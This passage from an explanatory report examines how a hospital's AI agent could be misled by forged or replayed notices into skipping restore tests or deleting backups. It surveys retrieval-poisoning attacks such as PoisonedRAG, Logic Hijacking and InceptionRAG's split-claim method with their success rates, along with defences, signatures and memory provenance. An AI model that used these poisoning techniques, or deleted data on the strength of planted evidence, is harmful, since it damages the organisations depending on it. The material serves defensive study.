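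After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the fault rate is 1%, ten times the rate in the example. Skipping tests breaks even at a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 ($1,000/$10 million). The agent would need 30,000 clean tests, costing $30 million, to lower the bound that far.

The bound is not a best estimate, however. An agent that used 1% as the fault rate would expect to lose $100,000 for each needed test it skipped, ten times the figure in the example. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire in decision calculations and recommends using all the available information instead.

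### A false-notice rate that nobody has measured

Even if the hospital has never caught a false retirement notice, f could still be above zero. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a family with the same problem. Casey, the newborn child of one of the researchers, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test had previously screened 13,000 newborns without a positive result.

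If the false-positive rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it was 1 in 13,000, the chance that Casey had the disorder was 4.9%, and at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance was 1.7%. The clean record was consistent with all three rates, so the chance could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

Smith and colleagues started from a prior estimate of 1 false positive in 1,000 tests, based on their understanding of the test and conversations with its developers. They gave that estimate the weight of 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 clean results lowered the estimate to 1 in 14,000, which implied a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

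The hospital could estimate f by searching for notices that contradict rules whose owners confirm they are in force. If it checked 600 such rules and found no false notice, the 95% upper bound on f would be 3/600, or 0.5%, which is about what the backup decision requires. But unlike Casey's test, which did not target Casey in particular, an attacker may choose this rule because it protects something valuable, so f could be higher for this rule than for the rules checked.

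That difference also matters when the agent judges how reliable a source is. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two Bayesian models. In the simpler one, by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, with even odds by default. If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the wiki is unreliable, this model gives an f of 1%. A forger who always announces a retirement would raise f to 2%, which would raise the chance that the rule is still needed from 17% to 30%.

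Both models also assume that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. That is reasonable for most witnesses, but an attacker has no need to forge a retirement notice for a rule that has already been retired. Forgeries therefore target rules still in force, so the wiki's average accuracy can make f look lower than it is.

### Forgers choose valuable targets

Suppose a forgery costs an attacker $2,000 in effort and risk, and works one time in ten. The attack is worth trying only if success would earn more than $20,000. Getting an agent to delete old training videos probably wouldn't earn that much, but destroying a hospital's last good copy of its patient records before demanding a ransom might earn millions. The hospital should therefore assume a higher f for the patient-record rule than for the training-video rule, even if both notices are on the same wiki.

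Higher stakes also lower the f that the hospital can tolerate. If losing the archive would cost $100 million instead of $10 million, overriding the rule would be worthwhile only if the chance that the rule is needed were below 1%. That requires an f below about 0.05%, so the agent needs stronger evidence when an attacker has more reason to forge it.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) found a similar effect in an economic model of people who can game the signals others use to judge them. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, the signal becomes more informative about their skill at gaming and less informative about how they would naturally behave. *Stakes and Signals* found an exception when it compared similar students in Brazil who took the same test either for school accountability or for admission to top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened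 when admission was at stake, probably because wealthy students prepared more, yet the scores became more informative about how students later did at college. Hospital staff might likewise take more care over notices about important rules, which would reduce honest errors even as forgery became more attractive.

The agent's standards also affect f. If it overrides important rules only on evidence that is hard to fake, fewer attackers will find a forgery worth the effort.

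### What a second notice is worth

Suppose the agent finds a second retirement notice in a different system. If false notices in the two systems arise independently, the second notice multiplies the odds that the rule is no longer needed by another 90, from 4.7 to about 426. The chance that the rule is still needed drops to 0.2%. Independent corroboration is therefore much stronger evidence than the 300 clean tests.

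If the same forger planted both notices, the second could be worth nothing. Its value depends on how likely it would be if the first were false:

| Chance of a second false notice, given a false first one | Odds that the rule is obsolete | Chance that the rule is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 426 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 43 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 8.5 | 10.5% |
| 90% | 4.7 | 17.4% |

In the last row, a second notice is equally likely whether the first is true or false, so finding it should not change the agent's estimate. If forgers always planted two notices while honest staff posted the second only 90% of the time, finding both would slightly raise the chance that the rule is still needed, to 19%.

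Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a stronger version of this effect in police line-ups. They assumed that in 1% of line-ups, bias leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the initial chance of guilt was 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise it to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each further identification made guilt less likely, because unanimity was evidence of a biased line-up.

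The text of the notices can't settle whether they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with two reports that agree, each with a 70% chance of being right, about a claim that starts at 50%. The claim is 70% likely if one report is a copy of the other, and 84.5% likely if they are independent. The words can be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the words can always give the right answer. The hospital's agent has to find out where each notice came from. A cancelled order for restore tests in the finance system is better corroboration than a meeting note that quotes the wiki, because faking the order requires access to another system.

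Models often misjudge how much a document should change their minds. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false news reports about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after a single report but none when a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one story. That was an overcorrection, because a set of reprints is still as much evidence as one report, and the note also made the model reject true claims.

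Telling models to count each source once doesn't always work either. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models probability puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports. The prompts stated how far the reports from one source shared their errors. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction to count each source once. When the researchers added it, both models followed it in all 744 cases and ignored useful evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies. The hospital's agent has a harder task than these models because nobody tells it how the notices are related.

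A vote among several agents adds no evidence if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed still accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting.

### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows the hospital's true prior or its true f, so a figure like 17% can suggest more precision than it has. Smith and colleagues suggest calculating the answer for several plausible priors and checking whether they all lead to the same action. The table shows the chance that the backup rule is still needed under several priors, with d at 90% and without the 300 tests.

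| f | Prior chance obsolete: 1% | Prior chance obsolete: 5% | Prior chance obsolete: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 35.5% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 52.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 84.6% | 51.4% | 18.2% |

With these losses, overriding is worthwhile in every case when f is 0.1% and in none when f is 5%. Between those values, the answer depends on the prior. The value of d matters much less because it can't exceed 100%. Even if every obsolete rule had a notice, the central figure of 17.4% would fall only to 16.0%. The agent should therefore focus on learning how easily a false notice could have reached it.

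An agent that has a 5% prior and deletes the backup to save money is acting as if f were below 0.5%, even if it has never estimated f.

An attacker can influence the prior too. Suppose a planted page led to the agent's March note, which raised its prior that the rule is no longer needed from 5% to 20%. When the agent finds the same attacker's retirement notice in May, with f still at 1%, it will count that attacker's evidence twice, put the chance that the rule is needed at 4.3%, and skip the test.

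## Can comparing or filtering documents expose the false one?

Software can check the hospital agent's search results by comparing them with one another, or with what the model learned in training, and then discard or outvote the ones that look wrong. Researchers have tested such defences almost entirely on factual questions with short correct answers.

### Letting each document vote

A model normally reads all its search results together, so one planted page can affect how it reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. The model replies "I don't know" if the text doesn't help. Software then combines the answers.

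If the question has fixed options, the software can take a majority vote. Suppose the agent asks whether the restore-test rule is still in force and receives ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, five lead the model to "yes", two lead it to a mistaken "no", and two leave it unsure. The planted passage can add only one vote, so "yes" still wins by 5 to 3. In general, the attacker can't change the result if

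votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > m,

where m is the number of planted passages and the votes come from the genuine passages alone. If the genuine vote had been 4 to 3, one planted passage could have forced a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, keep the ones that enough answers share, and ask the model to reply from those keywords alone. A keyword counts only once per answer, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

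The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if they know exactly how the defence works. For a small Mistral model given ten passages, with at most one planted, the guarantee covered 71% of 100 multiple-choice questions. It covered at most 38% when the model had to write short answers to questions from the same source. The hospital would also have to guess m, since it doesn't know how many pages an attacker has planted.

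The guarantee depends on useful genuine passages outnumbering planted ones. Otherwise, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone. They don't settle conflicts by date or search ranking, because an attacker can manipulate both.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, measured how an attack's success rate changes with the share of planted texts in the search results. They used PoisonedRAG's flat claims against a Llama 3.1 8B model protected by RobustRAG. The attack succeeded on 27% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when a fifth of the results were planted, 63% when three fifths were, and 83% when all were.

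### Looking for documents that resemble each other

TrustRAG, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, first looks for this kind of flood. An attacker who plants five versions of a claim usually produces five similar texts, so their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG sorts the search results into two clusters and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the texts' wording to avoid discarding genuine pages that share a cluster with a planted one.

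The model then writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining documents and sets aside conflicting or irrelevant material. Finally, it decides whether to rely on its own knowledge or on the documents.

The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| Defence | One planted text | All results planted |
|---|---|---|
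| None | 73% | 98% |
| Clustering only | 50% | 6% |
| Clustering and the model's own knowledge | 9% | 2% |

Clustering works well against many similar false documents but poorly against a single one, which has no near-copies. With a single false document, most of the protection came from the model's own knowledge. The model could answer 70% of these questions correctly without any documents.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses the same clue, removing documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster. But an organisation's genuine documents often resemble each other too. The hospital's staff may have pasted the restore-test rule into a manual, an induction guide and a checklist. Such a filter might remove all three and keep a single forged notice saying the rule has been retired. Nobody has tested that case, so it would be sensible for the hospital to try the filter on its own documents before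 relying on it.

Looking for unnatural writing is no more dependable. Zhou and colleagues measured how predictable each text was to a language model, and the scores for genuine and planted texts overlapped considerably.

### Rewriting, justifying and remembering

Some defences keep every document but change how the model uses it. The simplest rewrites each passage before the model reads it. This can break up strange strings or commands whose effect depends on exact wording, but a faithful rewrite of a false retirement notice still contains the claim that the rule has been retired.

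In InstructRAG, the model has to justify its use of evidence. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) gave a model questions, search results and the correct answers, and had it explain which documents were useful and how they led to each answer. Those explanations then serve as examples in the prompt or as training data, so that the model writes a similar explanation when it answers a new question.

Wei and colleagues designed the method to handle irrelevant or mistaken search results, and it improved accuracy there. They did not design it for deliberate attacks, and in one TrustRAG test it raised PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 48% to 63%. That test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages.

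*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes more use of what the model already knows. The model first writes a passage from memory, unless it has nothing reliable to add. It then receives any such passage alongside the search results, with each text labeled as coming from memory or search. It groups passages that agree, identifies conflicts and sets aside irrelevant material. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable one.

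In tests where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory and search results led to conflicting answers and one was correct, memory was right 47.4% of the time and the search results 52.6%, so neither is always the better guide. ASTUTE chose the correct answer in about 80% of such cases.

### How false updates fared

Zhao and colleagues tested these defences against two false-update attacks, their own Logic Hijacking and the simpler CorruptRAG. The tests again used one planted text per question, with Llama 3.1 8B reading five search results. Each figure is the share of 100 questions on which the attack succeeded.

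| Defence | Logic Hijacking, Natural Questions | Logic Hijacking, HotpotQA | CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | CorruptRAG, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 65% | 49% |
| InstructRAG | 71% | 75% | 57% | 55% |
| Rewriting passages | 63% | 77% | 58% | 47% |
| Answering from passages separately | 43% | 39% | 48% | 34% |
| ASTUTE | 30% | 46% | 35% | 29% |

Separate answering and ASTUTE helped most, but neither made successful attacks rare. InstructRAG did little, perhaps because a false update comes with a reason that the model can repeat in its justification. On the web searches in MS MARCO, Logic Hijacking succeeded on 40% of questions without a defence and 50% with InstructRAG, a rise that could be due to chance.

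The result for separate answering comes from an appendix test of a defence modelled on RobustRAG. The defence may have let so many attacks succeed because there were only five passages. Under RobustRAG's original settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in a fifth of the answers the model gives, or in three when there are many answers. With five answers, one appearance is enough, so every keyword from a single planted passage would survive.

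The danger to a real system could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. The answering model was small, and a stronger one might use the defences better. But the attackers reused the texts they had written for an undefended system, and texts written to defeat a particular defence might work better. The team also didn't measure how much separate answering harms the answers to ordinary questions.

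### Signs inside the model

A model's internal calculations may reveal a poisoned answer even when the answer's text looks normal. RevPRAG, by Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), uses the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. The researchers recorded these activations at the last token of the input, just before the model began its answer, for both correct answers based on accurate documents and false answers caused by an attack.

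They then trained a small neural network to place similar cases close together. The network gives each new answer the label of the nearest labelled example. In tests using models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, it caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If 10 of the agent's 10,000 lookups were poisoned, RevPRAG would flag about 10 poisoned answers and 100 correct ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. The hospital could still pause before a deletion when an alarm is raised.

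RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. It also needs examples of attacks to learn from. Tan and colleagues used three earlier attacks, none of them a false update, though users can add new ones. It is also unclear what the network has learned to recognise. If part of the signal comes from a conflict between the document and the model's memory, it could be weaker for a hospital rule that the model has never seen.

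### A false conclusion split between documents

Many filters check for a document that contains the attacker's answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the false conclusion between two documents in *InceptionRAG* so that neither contains it. In their example, the attacker wants a model to name Argentina as the winner of the 2018 World Cup. One document states that Argentina won a different tournament, and the other states that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both documents can infer the false answer.

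An attacker could plant one page in the hospital's documentation stating that the storage migration made all "legacy media checks" unnecessary, and another listing the restore test as one of those checks. A reviewer who read each page separately would find no mention of the restore-test rule in the first and only a harmless list in the second. Real policies also often put a general decision in one place and its scope in another, so the hospital can't simply reject every conclusion that depends on two pages.

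The researchers planted two documents among ten search results and tested five filters with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for four of the filters, with PoisonedRAG for comparison.

| Filter | What it looks for | InceptionRAG | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 88.0% | 32.3% |
| AVFilter | Passages that draw unusual attention from the model | 72.3% | 16.7% |
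| MIS | Contradictions between passages | 56.5% | 20.1% |
| RAGForensics | Text that another model judges to be malicious | 48.0% | 9.2% |
| FilterRAG | An unusual density of keywords | 40.6% | 3.4% |

The fifth filter, RAGDefender, did best, but InceptionRAG still succeeded on 28.9% of questions.

Splitting the claim accounts for only part of these results. The attackers also added phrases tuned to make the model favour the planted documents, and they could query the system up to 25 times per question to find phrases that worked. Without these phrases, the split claim succeeded on 42% of Natural Questions when no filter was running. An attacker with only one chance to plant a page would probably do worse than the results in the table.

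Models that are better at connecting facts may be easier to fool this way. The attack succeeded on 46% of Natural Questions queries with the small, older Llama 2 7B, about half its success rate with Gemini. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability.

Having the model answer from each document separately can stop the attack, even though checking each document separately misses it. A filter that approves both pages passes them to the model together, but a model that sees only one page at a time can't combine them. Zhang and colleagues found that answering separately lowered the attack's success rate across their datasets and models. It also noticeably reduced accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack, because the answers there depend on several passages. An agent researching a rule would often have the same difficulty, since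 it may need to combine a policy page, a list of exceptions and a post-mortem.

### When only one page holds the truth

None of these experiments involved the reason for a rule, so we can only infer how the defences would work in that case.

Suppose the true reason for restore tests appears in a single post-mortem, and an attacker plants one page attributing the tests to the old tape drive. If the model answers separately from each page, each explanation gets one vote, and pages that give no reason, such as schedules and price lists, produce only "I don't know". If the attacker repeats the false explanation in a ticket, it wins by 2 to 1. RobustRAG's guarantee would require at least m + 1 genuine pages giving the true reason to withstand m planted ones. For an old rule, perhaps only one person ever wrote the reason down. Copying the post-mortem would add votes for the true reason, but the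 attacker can also add copies of the false one.

A vote on whether the rule is still in force could fail even if the hospital has plenty of genuine pages. The post-mortem explains why the hospital adopted the rule, but not whether it still applies, so a careful model that reads only that page should answer "I don't know". The same is true of old instructions for running a test. The forged retirement notice might then be the only page that yields an answer, and it would win the vote 1 to 0.

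A less careful model might count every old page that mentions the rule as evidence that it still applies. That would block a lone forgery, but also a genuine retirement notice, which usually begins as one new page among many old ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring several sources to agree before the system overturns an established fact, which would have the same effect. Keeping a retired rule is the less harmful mistake, but an agent that always follows the older pages gains little from looking up the rule.

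The model's training can't settle the matter either. The model probably learned in training that testing backups is good practice, so it might treat any notice that ends the tests as suspect, whether false or genuine. But its training can't show whether this hospital retired the rule in March. For a more unusual rule, such as a ban on deleting one department's archive during an audit, the training may have included nothing relevant.

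ASTUTE allows for this by letting the model write nothing from memory. When Wang and colleagues allowed Claude up to one passage per question, it wrote an average of 0.69, so it wrote nothing for about 31% of questions, even though the questions concerned public facts. That share should be much higher for the hospital's private rules, and ASTUTE would then have only the search results to compare. If the model instead invented a plausible passage about the hospital, it would add another false document to the comparison.

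## What can signatures and version histories prove?

Even when the hospital's agent has no other page to compare with a retirement notice, it can check whether the notice came from the person named in it and whether a newer version has replaced it. Software companies have long used the same checks to protect updates.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Some logs use hashes, which are fingerprints of a text, to reveal deleted records. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

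A hash reveals a change only if the reader got the original hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit. An attacker who replaces a wiki page can also replace a hash printed at the bottom. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Beyond the Document*, recalculated the hashes of the files in four packages of professional documents, and all matched the accompanying lists. They pointed out that the matches did not establish who had approved the packages.

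A digital signature connects a hash to whoever holds a particular key. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An older method called RSA can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the notice's hash is 4. The signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can calculate 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and see that the remainder, 4, matches the hash. If a forger edits the notice and its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches.

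The forger would need the private key to sign the edited notice. Anyone could work out that key from a number as small as 33, which is 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are supposed to be too large to factor. Ed25519, a newer method, relies on different mathematics. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to sign 300 records. Verification correctly failed for all 900 copies with one altered byte and all 600 signatures made with the wrong key.

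An append-only log keeps every record and only adds new ones. Many logs combine their records' hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that a record is one of 1,024 in the log, the operator need only supply ten other hashes, which the reader combines with the record's own hash to recalculate the root. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

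### Six checks on a retirement notice

With these tools, the agent can put a retirement notice through six checks.

| Check | What the agent compares | What the check catches |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | The notice's hash with the hash that the signer signed | An edit made after signing |
| Valid signature | The signature with the named person's public key | A forger who doesn't have the private key |
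| Entitled key | The key with a list of keys that may retire this rule | A sincere notice from a storage engineer |
| Link to the old version | The old rule's hash, included in the notice, with the rule the agent has | A notice about another rule or an earlier version |
| Newest version | The notice's version number with the latest one in the official register | A notice that a later one has replaced |
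| Not revoked | The notice and its key with a list of withdrawn ones | A cancelled notice or a key reported stolen |

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, combine several of these checks in a signed policy chain. They were designing a system in which a model reads someone's personal archive, such as a diary, and they wanted to stop anything in the archive from changing the owner's rules. Version v of the policy is

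P(v) = (v, H(P(v − 1)), purposes, rules, disclosure, revision),

where H is the hash function, so each version contains the hash of the one before it. The owner's signature is

Sign(POLICY ∥ P(v)),

where ∥ means that the software joins the two texts before signing. The label POLICY prevents someone from taking a signature that the owner gave for another purpose and presenting it as approval of a policy.

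Suppose the hospital's current policy is version 7, which includes the restore-test rule. To retire the rule, version 8 must contain version 7's hash, be signed with the right key, and arrive through the channel reserved for policy changes. A wiki page can't retire the rule, however official it looks. In Alpay and Alpay's example, a diary entry such as "I should agree" doesn't count as consent.

They proved that an attacker who gets an altered record or an unauthorised policy past these checks must have forged a signature or found two texts with the same hash. The proof assumes that the keys are secret, the checking software works, and someone labelled each record correctly when it entered the archive.

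Alpay and Alpay also proved that a valid signature can't show that a statement is true. Suppose two hospitals have identical files, in which the head of data protection has signed the sentence "The new storage system detects every unusable backup." The sentence is true at one hospital and false at the other, where the head made an honest mistake. The text, keys and signature are the same, so software that has only these to go on must treat the two hospitals alike. Whether it answers "true" or "false", it will be wrong about one of them.

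To catch honest errors as well as forgeries, the agent needs evidence that would differ between the two hospitals, such as the result of a restore test. A more sophisticated verification method can't replace that evidence.

### Old notices that are still genuine

Suppose the hospital suspended restore tests for a month in 2024 while it replaced a server, then resumed them. The 2024 notice still has a valid signature from the right person, so an attacker can post it on the wiki again without stealing a key. This is called a replay. The notice also has a genuine link to the version it replaced. Its version number reveals the replay, because the notice is version 5 and the current policy is version 7.

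Software update systems have the same problem, since an attacker can offer users an old, genuine release with a known security hole. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a design for protecting updates, lists this as a rollback attack. The defence is to reject any file older than one already seen. An agent that starts each session with no memory can't recall which versions it has seen, so the software around it has to store the latest version number the agent accepted.

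An attacker can exploit that stored number with a fast-forward attack, raising the version number so far that every later genuine update looks old. A policy chain makes this harder because the agent accepts only the direct successor to the version it has.

In a freeze attack, the attacker hides new versions from the agent. Suppose the hospital really did retire its restore-test rule in March, found unusable backups in May, and reinstated the rule. An attacker who keeps sending the agent April's copy of the policy register can hide the reinstatement. The agent never sees a version older than the one it already has, so the rollback defence doesn't help.

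The Update Framework deals with this by making trust expire unless someone renews it. The hospital's register could issue a signed statement every day confirming which version is current. If the agent's latest statement is more than a day old, the agent can detect that it may have missed a change. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular confirmations "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the design, because the threat they address is fairly narrow. They would cost the hospital little, since if the register went offline, the agent would keep running $1,000 tests only until the register came back.

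An attacker can also combine genuine files that were never in force together. For example, the attacker might give the agent the new notice that retires restore tests alongside an old list of exceptions, from before the hospital added patient records to it. Signing the rule and its exceptions as one document, with one version number, would prevent this.

### What a public log adds

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates issued by certificate authorities. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a certificate for a site without the owner knowing. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities record the certificates they issue in public, append-only logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request.

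The hospital could do something similar by having its agent accept only retirement notices that appear in a log. A thief who used the head of data protection's key would then have to publish the false notice where the key's owner could see it. That helps only if someone reads the log before the agent acts, so the hospital could require a notice to be in the log for a week before the agent deletes anything because of it.

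Alpay and Alpay point out that a log's proofs show whether a record is in the log and whether the log still contains everything it did at an earlier checkpoint. They don't show that every real event reached the log, or that the reader has the newest copy. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one with the false notice for the agent and one without it for the head. The agent and the head would have to compare root hashes to detect this.

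### Signed notes in the agent's memory

If the agent signed its notes, its March note about the migration would pass a signature check because the agent did write it. The signature wouldn't show that the claim came from a fake page.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore store each memory's sources with its signature. Each memory has a trust level from 0, for trusted material, to 3, for material from outside. A new memory c takes its level from the memories and documents p that influenced it:

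trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among sources with w(p, c) > τ,

where w is the estimated influence of p on c, from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose the fake page has level 3, its influence on the March note is 0.9, and τ is 0.3. The note then gets level 3 as well. The agent can still use it to answer questions, but the system blocks sensitive actions that depend on it, such as deleting a backup.

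Ouyang and Hou compared this system with signatures alone on three attacks.

| Defence | False memory from an unregistered writer | False memory signed with the agent's own key | Agent's own summary of false material |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and sources | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

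The researchers scripted both the attacks and the agent's behaviour, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed, not how often it would work in practice. They ran a small test with live models, in which an outside document became a memory and the agent recalled it in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With the full system, neither model did. Twenty trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

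The system depends on recording every source and estimating its influence correctly. If the software misses the fake page, or puts its influence at 0.2, the March note counts as trusted. Repeated summarising can have the same effect. If the estimated influence is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each further one, it drops to about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴) by the fifth, which is below the threshold, so the warning disappears. Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests, but one also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

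Showing the model where each record came from may not be enough. In a small test by Alpay and Alpay, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from labelled records. After the researchers added five copies of a false summary, each labelled as a summary, it answered 32 correctly. When software removed the summaries before the model read anything, the input was the same as it had been originally, so the score was again 45. A larger model might make better use of the labels. The test did not include the signature checks.

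### Mistakes made before signing

Chen and colleagues studied what happens when software signs a record that a model wrote. In their experiment, one agent listed the requirements in a user's request, each with a quotation from the request and a condition that software could check. Other agents used the list to make a decision, such as how to configure access to a computer system. The table shows how often the final decision broke one of the user's requirements.

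| Model | List altered on the way, unsigned | List altered on the way, signed | No attack, signed | False line added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

With signing, the system rejected every list altered in transit, but then made no decision. Signing did nothing about errors already in the list. When the researchers added one false line to the request before the first agent read it, every resulting violation came from a list that was wrong before the software signed it. Even without an attack, models sometimes missed or misread a requirement. When the team gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list instead, the violations disappeared.

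The agents in this experiment made decisions, but none was researching whether a rule still applied. The same mistake could easily happen in the hospital. Suppose a committee retires restore tests for training videos, and a model drafts the notice from the minutes but leaves out the words "for training videos". If the head of data protection signs the notice without rereading the minutes, it will pass all six checks.

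Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing. Software had to find a source for each listed requirement and confirm that the list covered every "must" or "never" in the request. These checks blocked every violation that the false line had caused, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of attack-free requests with the three models. The team wrote the lists of words to look for after seeing the attacks, so a new attack might get through. The team also proposed, but did not test, showing an approver each requirement beside its source before signing anything irreversible. That would give the head of data protection a chance to notice the missing words.

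### Stolen keys, insiders and unsigned records

The guarantees in all three papers depend on private keys staying secret. The Update Framework instead assumes that attackers will steal some keys. It limits what each key can approve, requires several signatures for important changes, and provides a fast way to replace keys. Suppose each of three managers has a 1% chance of having a key stolen in a given year. If a retirement needs two of the three signatures, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 0.03%, provided the thefts are independent. If all three managers keep their keys on the same badly protected server, requiring two signatures adds very little protection.

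After the hospital revokes a stolen key, the agent has to decide whether to trust notices signed with that key before the theft. A signature doesn't prove when a notice was signed, because the thief can backdate a false one. If the hospital had logged its genuine notices as it issued them, the agent could keep trusting those and reject any notice signed with the stolen key that appeared after the theft.

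A weakness in the signature method itself could have the same effect as the theft of every key that uses it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected methods, but they reported no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards institute. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods sooner (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A hospital that is starting to sign its policies could use the NIST standards from the beginning and make sure it can switch methods later.

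No signature method protects against an authorised person who lies. If the head of data protection takes a bribe to retire the rule, the notice will still carry a valid signature. A log would preserve the evidence for investigators, but the backup may be gone before they look at it.

A notice that was correct when signed can also become wrong later. Suppose the head retired the rule because of a storage vendor's bulletin, and the vendor then withdrew the bulletin. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, point out that correcting or withdrawing evidence can undermine an approval even if the approved text hasn't changed. If the notice included the bulletin's hash, the agent could at least check whether that version was still current.

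Most of the hospital's older records, including the post-mortem that explains the restore-test rule, probably have no signatures. The hospital could sign its whole archive today, which would reveal any later changes. But if an attacker edited the post-mortem last month, the hospital would be signing the attacker's version.

### Withdrawn pages that stay in the search index

Revoking a notice in the official register doesn't remove it from the agent's search results. The search uses its own copies of the hospital's pages, which change only when the software updates them.

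Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language post on data poisoning, demonstrated the problem with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. After Eric revoked the edit, the register correctly listed the 30-day policy as current, but all five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version until Eric rebuilt the search collection. Because the search method always gave the same result for the same query, the five queries are a single demonstration and don't show how often this happens.

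Eric recommends treating a withdrawal as complete only when a test query no longer returns the old version and every cache and backup copy reflects the withdrawal. The hospital's agent can protect a single decision more simply by looking up the retirement notice directly in the official register just before it deletes a backup, whatever its search results contain.

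## Who may retire a rule, and how can software enforce it?

Checking a retirement notice against the official register protects the hospital only if the right people control the register. Someone has to decide in advance who may retire the restore-test rule and where its retirement must be recorded.

### A page can't prove its own authority

A forger can easily add a line to a false notice saying that the head of data protection has approved it as official policy. If the agent accepts that line as proof, anyone who can edit the notice can retire the rule. A second page confirming the approval doesn't help, because the attacker may have written that one too. The agent needs confirmation from a source the attacker can't edit, such as a list of rule owners that only senior management can change.

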